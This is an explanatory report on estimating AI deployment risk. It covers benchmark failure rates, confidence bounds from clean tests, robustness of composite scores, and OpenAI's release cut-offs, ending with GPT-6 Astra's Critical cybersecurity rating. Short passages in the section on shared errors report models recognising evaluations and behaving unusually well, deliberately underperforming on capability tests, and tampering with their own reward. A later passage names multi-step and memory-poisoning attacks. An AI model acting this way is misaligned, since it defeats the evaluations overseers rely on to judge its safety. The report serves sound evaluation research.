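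The last factor accounts for 79% of the variance. If the company tested so many questions that it knew the failure rate exactly, the upper end would fall only from 54 to 49. If it instead studied what people do with the answers and narrowed the last factor to within a factor of 3, the range would shrink to between 0.8 and 20.

The expected number of admissions is also higher than four, because the possible values extend much further above four than below it. If the errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale, the average is about ten. The company should use that average if it wants to weigh the expected harm against the benefits of release.

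### Weighting failures by how common the requests are

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% used pass-or-fail rates as their main or only measure. As a step towards estimating risk, they suggest multiplying a model's failure rate in each category by how common that kind of request is.

They illustrate this with failure rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark that measures how often models refuse harmful requests, and frequencies from WildChat, the public collection of conversations mentioned earlier. The table shows the results for Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. (One of the paper's tables swaps some figures for violence and sexual content, so these follow its appendix.)

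| Category | Failure rate | Share of real requests | Failures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 15.2% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 19.4% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

The failure rate for sexual content is about nine times the rate for self-harm, but the expected number of failures is about 1,000 times as high.

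Yu and colleagues' claim that this adjustment preserves the ranking of models is true within a category but not always for total expected failures. Claude 3 Opus refused 85.1% of requests on average across the four categories, slightly more than the 82.9% for Llama 3 8B. But Opus did worse on sexual content, by far the most common category, so its expected total is about 2,000 failures per 100,000 requests, compared with 1,370 for Llama.

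A total like this counts an explicit story and instructions for self-harm as equally bad, so it still needs a measure of severity. It also assumes that models fail as often on real requests as on the benchmark's prompts, which may be more extreme than typical requests. OpenAI's simulation of deployment avoids this assumption by testing the new model on real conversations.

### Adding the size of the loss

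Yu and colleagues also estimate a yearly loss in dollars, using copyright as their example. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users who each make ten requests a day, or about 3.65 million requests a year. About 1% of WildChat requests use a known jailbreak pattern. GPT-4 Turbo reproduced protected material in 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright tests with jailbreaks. The researchers put the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit or payment at 0.2%, and the typical award at $31,591. Multiplying the yearly requests by the three percentages and the award gives about $14,000, which they round to $10,000.

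Several of these inputs are stand-ins. No figure was available for the share of jailbreaks that involve copyright, so the calculation in effect counts all of them as doing so. The 0.2% is the number of federal copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices in a public database. Those notices mostly concern material that anyone can find online, whereas a copyright owner may never see a private chat.

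An expected loss also requires the ordinary mean of the awards, whereas the typical award is their mean on a logarithmic scale. Awards vary widely, and an award two standard deviations above the typical one on that scale is $2.9 million. If the awards follow a lognormal distribution, their ordinary mean is about 13 times the typical award, and the expected loss is closer to $180,000 a year. A few very large awards account for most of the difference.

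The same paper shows how strongly the number of users can affect an estimate. The researchers tested models in simulated conversations with American teenagers about mental health, then multiplied the results by estimates of how many teenagers use each company's product. In scenarios about suicide attempts that caused an injury, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of the standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for gpt-5.6-sol, because the researchers assumed that ChatGPT had 59% of the users and Claude 3%.

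The published figures imply a burden per conversation about one and a half times as high for claude-sonnet-5. A public health agency might care more about the total, but a school choosing an assistant should look at the figure per conversation. Neither number is a count of teenagers harmed. The figures for Gemini in the same table don't fit the paper's formula, so readers should treat the other figures with some caution too.

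### What a clean test proves

If we enter a failure rate of zero, the whole product becomes zero, however common the situation or severe the harm. A test without failures doesn't justify this. Suppose a model passes all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the chance of a clean result is $(1-p)^{520}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval:

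$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/520} = 0.57\%.$$

The result is therefore compatible with up to 57,000 failures in ten million similar requests. For any large number of prompts $n$, the bound is close to $3/n$.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that clean tests are still good evidence about common failures. She compares two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures is about 14 times as likely under the lower rate, which is fairly strong evidence for it. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result is only 1.3 times as likely under the lower rate, so the test hardly helps distinguish them.

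The next table shows how many prompts a model must pass without a failure.

| Standard of evidence | 1% failure rate | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Passing is ten times as likely at half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 questions. Suites of this size can provide useful information about failures that happen once in 100 requests, but very little about those that happen once in 10,000.

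Prompts written from the same template also provide less information than independent ones. If each template produces 25 prompts whose results have a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 2%.

The "similar requests" condition also matters. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Without evidence that they do, even a perfect result sets no limit on how often attackers will succeed.

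Skilled attackers can provide more evidence with far fewer trials. Suppose a red team breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for an unsafe one. If the team instead broke 85% of acceptable models, the ratio would be only 1.5. A high success rate against models known to be unsafe therefore isn't enough to make a red team's failure reassuring. The developer also needs to know how often the team breaks acceptable models, and that rate is especially hard to measure.

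### Failures that appear once in thousands of answers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so testing each prompt once may miss a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models, without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B chose the most likely next word at each step, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5 7B also had a rate of 1.6% with one answer per request, but 63.9% with 10,000, so the single-answer test missed a difference between the models.

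An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and small errors matter a lot at these rates. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would have at least one false alarm in 10,000 tries. Only 17.9% of requests had any flagged answer from Olmo 3 7B, so the judge's false alarm rate was probably lower than that, at least on some models' answers.

Generating 10,000 answers to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. If $k$ answers $x_1, \dots, x_k$ come from the altered model, the estimate is

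$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(x_i)}\,h(x_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose the original model answers a request harmfully once in 10,000 tries. A sample of 500 of its answers would probably contain no harmful ones. If the altered model answers harmfully 20% of the time, 500 of its answers contain about 100 harmful ones. If the original model is 2,000 times less likely to give each of those 100 answers, the estimated rate for the original model is 100/2,000 divided by 500, which is one in 10,000.

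In the experiments, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It needs access to the model's internal workings, so outside testers can't use it on a model they reach only through a chat window. The estimates also apply only to particular prompts, and even an innocent rewording sometimes changed the probability of harm by orders of magnitude. To calculate the product, a developer needs the average probability over the requests people will actually make. Angell and colleagues report that estimates for one set of prompts could predict the average and worst-case risk on prompts they had not tested.

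### Attack scenarios and expert estimates

The medicine example used one rough number for everything between a dangerous answer and a hospital admission. SaferAI, the nonprofit that rated companies' safety frameworks, has tried to split this last step into parts for cyberattacks and estimate each part separately.

In a pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts how likely a criminal group with an AI model would be to succeed at creating and deploying malware against a large company. They specified the hardest task the model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and gave the experts a baseline of 25% for a group without AI. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for models available at the time and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest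 puzzles.

The experts discussed the puzzles in two groups, which reached different conclusions. For one puzzle, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours, the five experts whose answers counted first gave probabilities of 32%, 35%, 40%, 55% and 60%. After discussion, the three in one group gave 55–60% and the two in the other both gave 33%. The largest change was one expert's move from 40% to 55%, which left the estimates more clearly divided than before.

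The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The others thought that the puzzles were too tidy to show much about real attacks. Relative to the baseline, the first group expected about four times as much help from AI as the second. Running more models on Cybench would not settle this disagreement, which is about what the scores mean, but an uplift study might.

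Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to whole attacks. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general method, which has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios. The study has nine, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.
2. Divide the risk in each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
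3. Estimate these factors for a world without useful AI, using data on past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose tests that bear on the factors. The study uses Cybench and BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software vulnerabilities.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task.
6. Draw values at random from the experts' ranges many times and multiply them, to get a distribution of yearly losses.

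An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance that an attempt succeeds is itself a product of the chances of passing each one, and small errors in estimating those chances compound. If an attack has seven stages and the true chance of passing each is 80%, the attacker succeeds 21% of the time. An expert who estimates 85% for each stage will put the overall chance at 32%.

Asking experts for so many numbers is slow. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each of the nine experts gave 50 estimates in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model play the part of five different experts. On the scenario that both the humans and the model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts'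 estimate of the increase in total risk was much larger, in some cases more than ten times the model's. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of late 2025 raised the expected losses. Losses appeared to fall in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and state espionage. The simulated experts thought that current AI tools might slow skilled attackers down, but they tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline. Cutting off the high end of a range skewed towards high values lowers its average even if the median stays the same, so at least part of the fall may be an artefact of the narrower ranges. No single factor explained most of the uncertainty in total losses.

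Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model, which amounts to setting $m$ to 1 in the product. They justify this by noting that people can still jailbreak frontier models, but it means that their estimates don't reflect any reduction in harm from better safeguards. They also leave out most of what defenders might do in response, and acknowledge that the method may handle rare, extreme losses badly. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

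### Prices for some failures and limits for others

A total in dollars requires a price for every kind of harm. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose pricing only the failures for which a price makes sense, such as a refund issued by mistake, and setting fixed limits on the rest. RADE stands for risk-adjusted deployment efficiency. It applies to a whole system, including any human reviewers, and its value per request is

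$$\text{RADE} = U - \lambda\Big(C + \sum_k p_k L_k\Big).$$

$U$ is the value of the tasks completed correctly, $C$ is the cost of computing, retries and human review, and $p_k$ and $L_k$ are the probability and cost of each failure that is assigned a cost. The factor $\lambda$ converts costs into the units of $U$ and equals 1 if both are in dollars. The probability of a severe failure, such as a dangerous clinical error, must stay below a limit $\varepsilon_k$. Delay, computing resources and the exposure of private data also have limits.

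Suppose customer service system A is worth $0.80 per request, costs $0.10 to run and issues a wrongful $20 refund in 1% of cases. Its net value is $0.50 per request. System B is worth $0.90, costs the same to run and makes the refund error half as often, so its net value is $0.70. But the limit for disclosing sensitive personal data is once in 10,000 requests, and B does so once in 5,000, while A does so once in 50,000. The company therefore has to choose A, although B would earn more. Savings on refunds can compensate for slower work, but not for exceeding the disclosure limit.

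Abbas and colleagues subtract costs instead of dividing by them because a ratio can rank a cheap system that does little above a more useful one. In their example, each completed request is worth $1. One system completes 20% of requests and costs $0.01 per request, while another completes 90% and costs $0.10 per request. The cheaper system has a higher ratio of value to cost (20 against 9) but a much lower net value per request ($0.19 against $0.80).

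A fixed limit on the failure rate per request can be hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 100,000 requests, a company would need about 300,000 independent tests without a failure. Such a limit also ignores the number of requests. At one severe error per 100,000 requests, a service that handles ten million requests a year could still make 100 severe errors in that time.

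A limit still puts an implicit price on errors. If the company could prevent 50 of those 100 errors for $5 million but decides that the existing limit is strict enough, it has judged that preventing an error is worth less than $100,000. But the limit does stop a manager from trading severe errors for revenue case by case, which may be the best reason to have one.

### What the extra detail buys

A simple score can sometimes rank models as well as a product does. If two models would have the same users, safeguards and harm per failure, then $N$, $a$, $m$ and $h$ are the same for both. The model with the lower failure rate therefore has the lower expected harm, and estimating the other factors would not change the ranking.

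Those factors matter when the releases differ, such as one that is open and one for vetted partners, or when the developer must compare different kinds of harm. The estimate of harm is also in units such as hospital admissions or dollars, which people can weigh against the benefits. It also shows where better information would help most, which in the medicine example was not another round of testing.

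The inputs vary a good deal in quality.

| Input | Available evidence | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|
| Requests and how often the situation arises | Records from earlier models | How people will use new abilities |
| Failure rate | Tests and simulated deployment | Very rare failures, and behaviour unlike that in tests |
| Failures that safeguards miss | Red-teaming | Attacks that nobody has tried yet |
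| Harm per missed failure | Past incidents, uplift studies and expert estimates | Most of it, for harms without precedent |
| Prices and limits | Court awards and insurance costs, for some harms | Value judgements that data cannot settle |

The developer can compare two filters without knowing $h$. If a new filter halves the share of failures that get through and changes nothing else, it halves the expected harm, whether that was four hospital admissions or 400. But the developer needs an estimate of $h$ to decide whether either filter makes the release acceptable, and for a biological attack that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 100.

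## Testing whether the decision depends on the weights or on shared errors

A developer could reasonably have chosen other tests, weights or combining rules. If one of those choices would have reversed the release decision, the decision-makers should know. A spreadsheet or a short program is enough to check this. Errors that affect many tests in the same way are harder to detect, because changing the weights doesn't remove them.

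### Check for dominance first

The table shows invented results for eight models from three developers, Ash, Birch and Cedar. All scores are percentages, and higher means more dangerous.

| Model | Virology questions answered correctly | Jailbreak attempts that succeed | Harmful agent tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash 1 | 24 | 10 | 12 |
| Ash 2 | 30 | 18 | 20 |
| Birch 1 | 26 | 38 | 24 |
| Birch 2 (accepted) | 32 | 30 | 16 |
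| Cedar 1 | 18 | 22 | 14 |
| Cedar 2 | 44 | 26 | 22 |
| Birch 3 (new) | 28 | 22 | 15 |
| Birch 4 (new) | 40 | 24 | 13 |

Birch has released Birch 2 and judged its risk acceptable. It now wants to release Birch 3 or Birch 4 to the same users, with the same tools and safeguards.

Birch 3 scores lower than Birch 2 on every test. If $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the two models' scores on test $j$, the difference between their composites is

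$$\sum_j w_j(x_j-y_j).$$

If no weight is negative, every term is negative or zero, so no choice of weights can make Birch 3 look more dangerous. Economists call this dominance. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves that, conversely, an option that beats another under all possible weights must be at least as good on every score. It adds that dominance still holds after any rescaling that keeps the order of the scores on each test. Birch therefore doesn't have to decide how many points of virology are worth one point of jailbreak resistance. Combining the scores with a geometric mean or a maximum can't reverse the comparison either.

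AI companies already use a looser version of this check. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a guide from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls it a relative capability assessment. A new model can pass by being broadly less capable than one already judged safe without safeguards, or by being about as capable as one that needed safeguards, provided it gets similar ones. Unlike strict dominance, the second route allows gradual drift. If each of ten successive models scores two points worse than the last, which might count as "about as capable" every time, the tenth is 20 points worse than the original.

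One model can appear to dominate another by chance. Birch 3 scored only one point better than Birch 2 on agent tasks. If each model attempted 500 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so Birch 3 could be slightly worse at them. The tests may also not cover a new ability. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model that gains an ability such as operating a computer may need a separate assessment, even if it scores lower on the existing benchmarks.

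Dominance is also rare when there are many different tests. With ten uncorrelated tests, a new model that is as dangerous overall as the old one has about a one in 1,000 chance of scoring lower on all ten.

### Vary the choices and count the flips

Birch 4 is safer than Birch 2 on jailbreaks and agent tasks but more dangerous on virology, so neither is safer on every measure. Suppose Birch accepts a new model if its composite risk score is no higher than Birch 2's. With equal weights and scores standardised on the six older models, Birch 4's composite is 0.13 lower, so it passes.

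1. Draw 10,000 sets of weights. For each test, take a random number between 0 and 1 and calculate minus its logarithm, then divide each result by their total. This makes all sets of positive weights that add up to 1 equally likely.
2. Drop one test at a time.
3. Leave one developer's older models at a time out of the averages and standard deviations used for rescaling.
4. Try another way of rescaling and other combining rules.
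5. Make several of these changes at once, because they can have a different effect together.
6. Each time, record whether the decision flips.

The table shows what happens to Birch 4 when we make one change at a time.

| Change | Does Birch 4 now look more dangerous than Birch 2? |
|---|---|
| Random weights | In 35% of draws |
| Drop virology | No |
| Drop jailbreaks | Yes |
| Drop agent tasks | Yes |
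| Leave out Ash | No |
| Leave out Birch | No |
| Leave out Cedar | Yes |
| Min-max rescaling | No |
| Geometric mean of the raw scores | No |
| Maximum of the standardised scores | Yes |

Cedar matters because its two models have the lowest and highest virology scores. Without them, the standard deviation on that test falls from 8.1 to 3.2 points. Birch 4's eight extra points on virology then count as 2.5 standard deviations instead of 1.0.

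We can test how the choices interact by combining the four versions of the comparison group (all developers, or all but one) with the four sets of tests, two ways of rescaling, and either the average or the maximum. That gives 64 combinations with equal weights, and the decision flips in 34 of them. Switching between standardising and min-max rescaling never changes the decision. Dropping agent tasks flips the decision when we average the scores with all developers included, but not when we also leave out Ash. Changing one choice at a time would not have revealed this.

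All 34 flips occur in combinations that include virology, so the only question in dispute is whether Birch 4's extra virology knowledge outweighs its better behaviour on the other tests. The figures of 34 out of 64 and 35% both depend on which alternatives we chose to include, and some of those may be much more sensible than others, so neither figure is the probability that Birch 4 is more dangerous.

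Finding out which weights lead to which decision is more useful. *SMAA-2*, a method for groups that can't agree on weights, is based on the same idea. Birch 4 looks more dangerous if virology gets more than about 41% of the weight, no matter how the other two tests split the rest. Foster and colleagues use a related measure of robustness: how much of the original weighting could be replaced with any other set of weights without reversing the comparison. Here it is only 11%.

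People who disagree about exact weights may still agree on limits. Seth and McGillivray test only weights between an agreed minimum and maximum for each component. If Birch's experts agree that each test should get between 25% and 40% of the weight, Birch 4 passes under every weighting within those limits. Birch should settle the limits before it sees the results, since it could otherwise choose a maximum just below 41% to make Birch 4 pass.

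### What moved a published index

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) recommends varying all the uncertain choices in a single simulation. Its example is the Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures, such as patents and years of schooling, to rank countries. The simulation changed the rescaling, the combining rule, the weighting method and the expert who supplied the weights, and sometimes dropped a measure.

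Among 23 countries, the average change in rank was almost three places. The combining rule alone accounted for about 25% of the variation in that average, dropping a measure for 15%, the choice of expert for 7%, the weighting method for 4% and rescaling for almost none. About half the variation came from interactions between the choices. Switching from an ordinary average to a geometric mean moved South Korea from fifth to 16th, probably because its very low scores on two measures reduce a geometric mean more.

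The index became much more stable when the simulation kept the ordinary average throughout. This is a good reason to settle the combining rule before spending much time on the weights, and to base that rule on how the harm occurs rather than on stability, since the ordinary average might give stable results that are wrong.

### Stability has a cost

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, looked for the changes that would disrupt a ranking most. They studied seven benchmarks that average results over several tasks, and considered what would happen if random labels replaced some of the correct answers. If a share $\alpha_j$ of task $j$ stays intact, model $i$'s score changes from $s_{ij}$ to

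$$\alpha_j s_{ij}+(1-\alpha_j)p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the score that any model would get on the random part. That second term is the same for every model, so it can't affect the ranking. Adding noise to a task therefore has the same effect as reducing its weight.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six tasks, the worst combination of noise reversed the order of 13% of pairs among 100 models, even though every task kept at least half its original answers and so no task's weight was more than twice another's. Across the benchmarks, disagreement between tasks correlated at 0.96 with how much the ranking could change. The artificial benchmarks that Zhang and Hardt added for comparison, one with identical tasks and another with random scores, may partly explain that figure. The real benchmarks and models are also old, but the pattern follows from the algebra of correlated scores, which doesn't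 depend on their age.

A composite of nearly identical tests is stable because they all measure the same thing. A developer could therefore make a decision look robust by removing the test that disagrees with the others. If Birch dropped the virology test, Birch 4 would dominate Birch 2 and pass every check, but only because Birch had removed its one bad result.

Zhang and Hardt also examined 11 benchmarks that rank models by how often they beat other models. In over half of these, adding weaker models could move one of the top models by at least half the length of the top group's ranking. In one of their examples, two models tie for first place across nine tasks. A new model then loses to one of them on all nine tasks but beats the other on three, which breaks the tie even though the tied models' results haven't changed. A composite that uses win rates therefore needs a fixed group of opponents,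 just as standardised scores need a fixed comparison group. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a free Python package, calculates how much tasks disagree and how sensitive the ranking is.

Composites of capability scores are less exposed to these problems because the scores are strongly correlated. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), for example, one component accounts for 67.1% of the variance across agent benchmarks.

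### Disagreement at a cut-off

Two composites can rank models almost identically and still disagree about which ones need added safeguards. Take two standardised composites, $A$ and $B$, that are jointly normal with correlation $r$, and suppose each has its cut-off at the median. We can write

$$B = rA+\sqrt{1-r^2}\,E,$$

where $E$ is independent of $A$ and has the same distribution. If we plot every model at the point $(A, E)$, the points form a round cloud, and every direction from the centre is equally likely. The cut-off for $A$ is a straight line through the centre. The cut-off for $B$ is another, at an angle of $\arccos(r)$ to it. The composites disagree about the models that fall in the two wedges between the lines, and these make up

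$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi}$$

of the total. (This is also the formula for how many pairs change order.) The share is 9% at a correlation of 0.96, the agreement between equal weights and weights of 1 to 5 in the earlier example with five tests. Out of 20 models, about two would get added safeguards under one composite but not the other.

A stricter cut-off produces fewer disagreements, but they matter more because they involve a larger share of the flagged models. If each composite flags the 5% of models it rates most dangerous, the two disagree about only 2.3% of all models at the same correlation. Yet nearly a quarter of the models that one composite flags would pass under the other.

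Most disagreements between $A$ and $B$ concern models close to the cut-off. If the cut-off is the median, a model 0.1 standard deviations above it on $A$ has a 37% chance of being below it on $B$, but a model 0.5 standard deviations above it has only a 4% chance. A developer should therefore report how far a model is from the cut-off, and look more closely at any model that a defensible change of weights would move across it.

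### Errors that many tests share

All these checks assume the test results are accurate. If Birch 3 recognised the jailbreak tests and behaved unusually well in them, 34% of real attempts might succeed, rather than the 22% recorded. Birch 3 would then no longer dominate Birch 2, which scored 30%, but it would still look safer under every set of weights applied to the recorded scores.

Changing the weights can't reveal an error that lowers every score equally. If each standardised score is too low by $b$ and the weights add up to 1, the composite is

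$$\sum_j w_j(z_j-b)=\sum_j w_jz_j-b.$$

If a shared error makes every score too low by $b$, their weighted average is also too low by $b$, whatever the weights. If the error is the same for the old and new models, it cancels when we compare them, but not when we compare either with a fixed cut-off. If the new model has a larger error, for example because it is better at recognising tests, its score will be too low relative to the old model's.

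Errors needn't be identical to cause trouble. Suppose 20 tests each have an error with a variance of 1, and every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.3. The error in the average then has variance

$$\frac{1+19\times0.3}{20}=0.335.$$

Averaging therefore leaves 33.5% of the error variance of one test, by the same formula as for the effective number of tests, compared with 5% if the errors were independent. Of the 33.5%, 30 percentage points come from error that all the tests share, and only 3.5 from error that differs between them. Running 200 such tests instead of 20 would reduce the total only to 30.4%.

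Adding one test with independent errors reduces the combined variance more than adding those 180 extra tests. If the new test has the same error variance as each of the others and gets a quarter of the total weight, the combined variance falls to 25.1%. A small human study could therefore be more valuable than many more automated tests.

A developer can't determine the correlation between errors from test scores alone. Two jailbreak tests may give similar results because both measure real weaknesses, or because the same faulty grader marked both. To tell which, the developer has to change how it measures, for instance by asking people to grade some of the same answers.

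### Where shared errors come from

Bengio and colleagues say that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A model that does so may behave better than usual in a safety evaluation or deliberately underperform on a capability test. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, a perspective article without new data, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn that good behaviour under one kind of oversight may not carry over to another.

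Weak elicitation means testers fail to bring out what a model can do. If they use the same poor prompts or limited tools in every test, all the capability scores will be too low. Refusals can have the same effect, because a model that declines to answer virology questions may look ignorant. The number of attempts also matters. Angell and colleagues sampled repeatedly and found harmful answers that a single attempt had missed.

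A model has an advantage on any test whose questions were in its training data. This contamination may make it look more capable than it is on a public virology exam and safer than it is on a public set of harmful requests. In a composite that includes both tests, the errors may partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice. Emmerson and colleagues left the original benchmark items out of their index because of this risk.

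An AI grader can repeat the same mistake across thousands of answers. Jin and colleagues' grader, for example, gave higher marks than human experts did for both defence and severity. The higher defence marks make models look safer, while the higher severity marks make their harmful answers look worse. Adding more questions would make both averages more precise but wouldn't bring them closer to the experts' marks.

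Training a model to raise its composite score can improve the score more than it improves safety. A developer might train the model to refuse requests that resemble those in the tests, while it still complies with other harmful requests. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which language models that could influence their own reward went as far as tampering with it.

Selection has a similar effect even if nobody trains on the tests. Suppose a developer makes ten equally dangerous versions of a model and releases the one with the lowest average risk score over 20 tests. If the errors on the tests are independent and each has a standard deviation of three points, the chosen version will look about one point safer than it is. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.3 between tests, it will look 2.7 points safer. The developer therefore needs to test the chosen version again with material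 that wasn't used to choose it.

### Matching remedies to errors

No single remedy addresses all five sources.

| Source of error | What helps | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|
| Model recognises tests | Tests based on real conversations, and checks after release | Held-back tests that still look like tests |
| Weak elicitation | Expert red-teaming and uplift studies | New questions asked in the same way |
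| Contaminated data | Held-back questions written after training | Different weights for the public tests |
| One AI grader | Human grading of a sample, and a grader of another kind | Checks after release that use the same grader |
| Training towards the composite | Held-back tests of several kinds, and checks after release | More tests that developers can train on |

OpenAI's deployment simulation, for example, gives a model less reason to suspect it is being tested, but the simulation can't reveal a faulty grader because the same grader scored both the forecasts and the outcomes.

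A held-back test becomes less reliable if a developer runs it, adjusts the model and runs it again, because the test is then part of the process it was supposed to check. An outside evaluator could keep the questions secret and report only whether the model passed, but a developer who can try many times could still learn something from the results.

Checks after release can find problems that short tests miss. Kasneci and Kasneci describe attacks that spread a harmful goal over several innocent-looking requests, and false information that an AI agent stores in its memory and later treats as fact. To catch these, a developer has to examine whole conversations and later sessions, since each answer may look harmless alone. These checks come too late for severe, immediate harm. They also work poorly for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor its use or recall it.

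When a check reveals a shared error, the developer has to correct the scores or the cut-off, since new weights won't remove it. Suppose Birch's AI grader recorded jailbreak success rates of 24% for Birch 4 and 30% for Birch 2. People then regrade a sample of answers and find that the grader missed a third of the successful jailbreaks but raised no false alarms. The true rates are therefore about one and a half times the recorded ones, or 36% and 45%. Birch 4 still looks safer than Birch 2 on this test, but if Birch requires added safeguards at 35%, both models need them, although their recorded rates were below the cut-off.

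## How developers and regulators reach release decisions

OpenAI sets separate cut-offs for different kinds of harm, rather than adding up its test results and releasing a model if the total is low enough. It reviews the safeguards of any model that reaches a cut-off. An internal committee then makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Other developers and the EU's Code of Practice also set separate cut-offs for different risks. Composite scores have a minor role, mostly as a measure of how fast AI is improving.

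### OpenAI's cut-offs

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could contribute to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two cut-offs, paraphrased in the table.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
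| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, or makes it five times as fast as in 2024 for several months |

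Under OpenAI's framework, a model that reaches the High level in any area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI judges each area separately, so poor knowledge of biology can't offset a Critical result in cybersecurity. An earlier version of the framework also had low and medium levels, but OpenAI dropped them because they didn't affect its decisions.

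OpenAI sets cut-offs for an area only if the area meets five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the harm to happen and a way to test for the capability behind it. The harm must also be severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or beyond remedy. OpenAI excludes persuasion under these criteria and handles it through other policies. It treats nuclear weapons as a research topic, partly because nobody can fully study them without classified information. OpenAI therefore has no cut-off for a danger it can't yet test for, however severe.

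OpenAI used to measure the effect of safeguards by repeating the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. It now calls this approach flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. A model might score low on the repeated test only because it refused the testers' standard questions, so a low score is weak evidence that the safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

### How GPT-6 Astra got its rating

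OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It was the first model that the company rated Critical in cybersecurity.

The rating process starts with automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a cut-off. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group considers all the evidence and isn't bound by the preset scores. It can conclude that the model has or hasn't reached the cut-off, or ask for further work such as tests by outside experts.

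OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why the company chose Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was worried that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system. It escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer, and it gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account.

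OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports more mixed results from the security company Irregular. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) that involved finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

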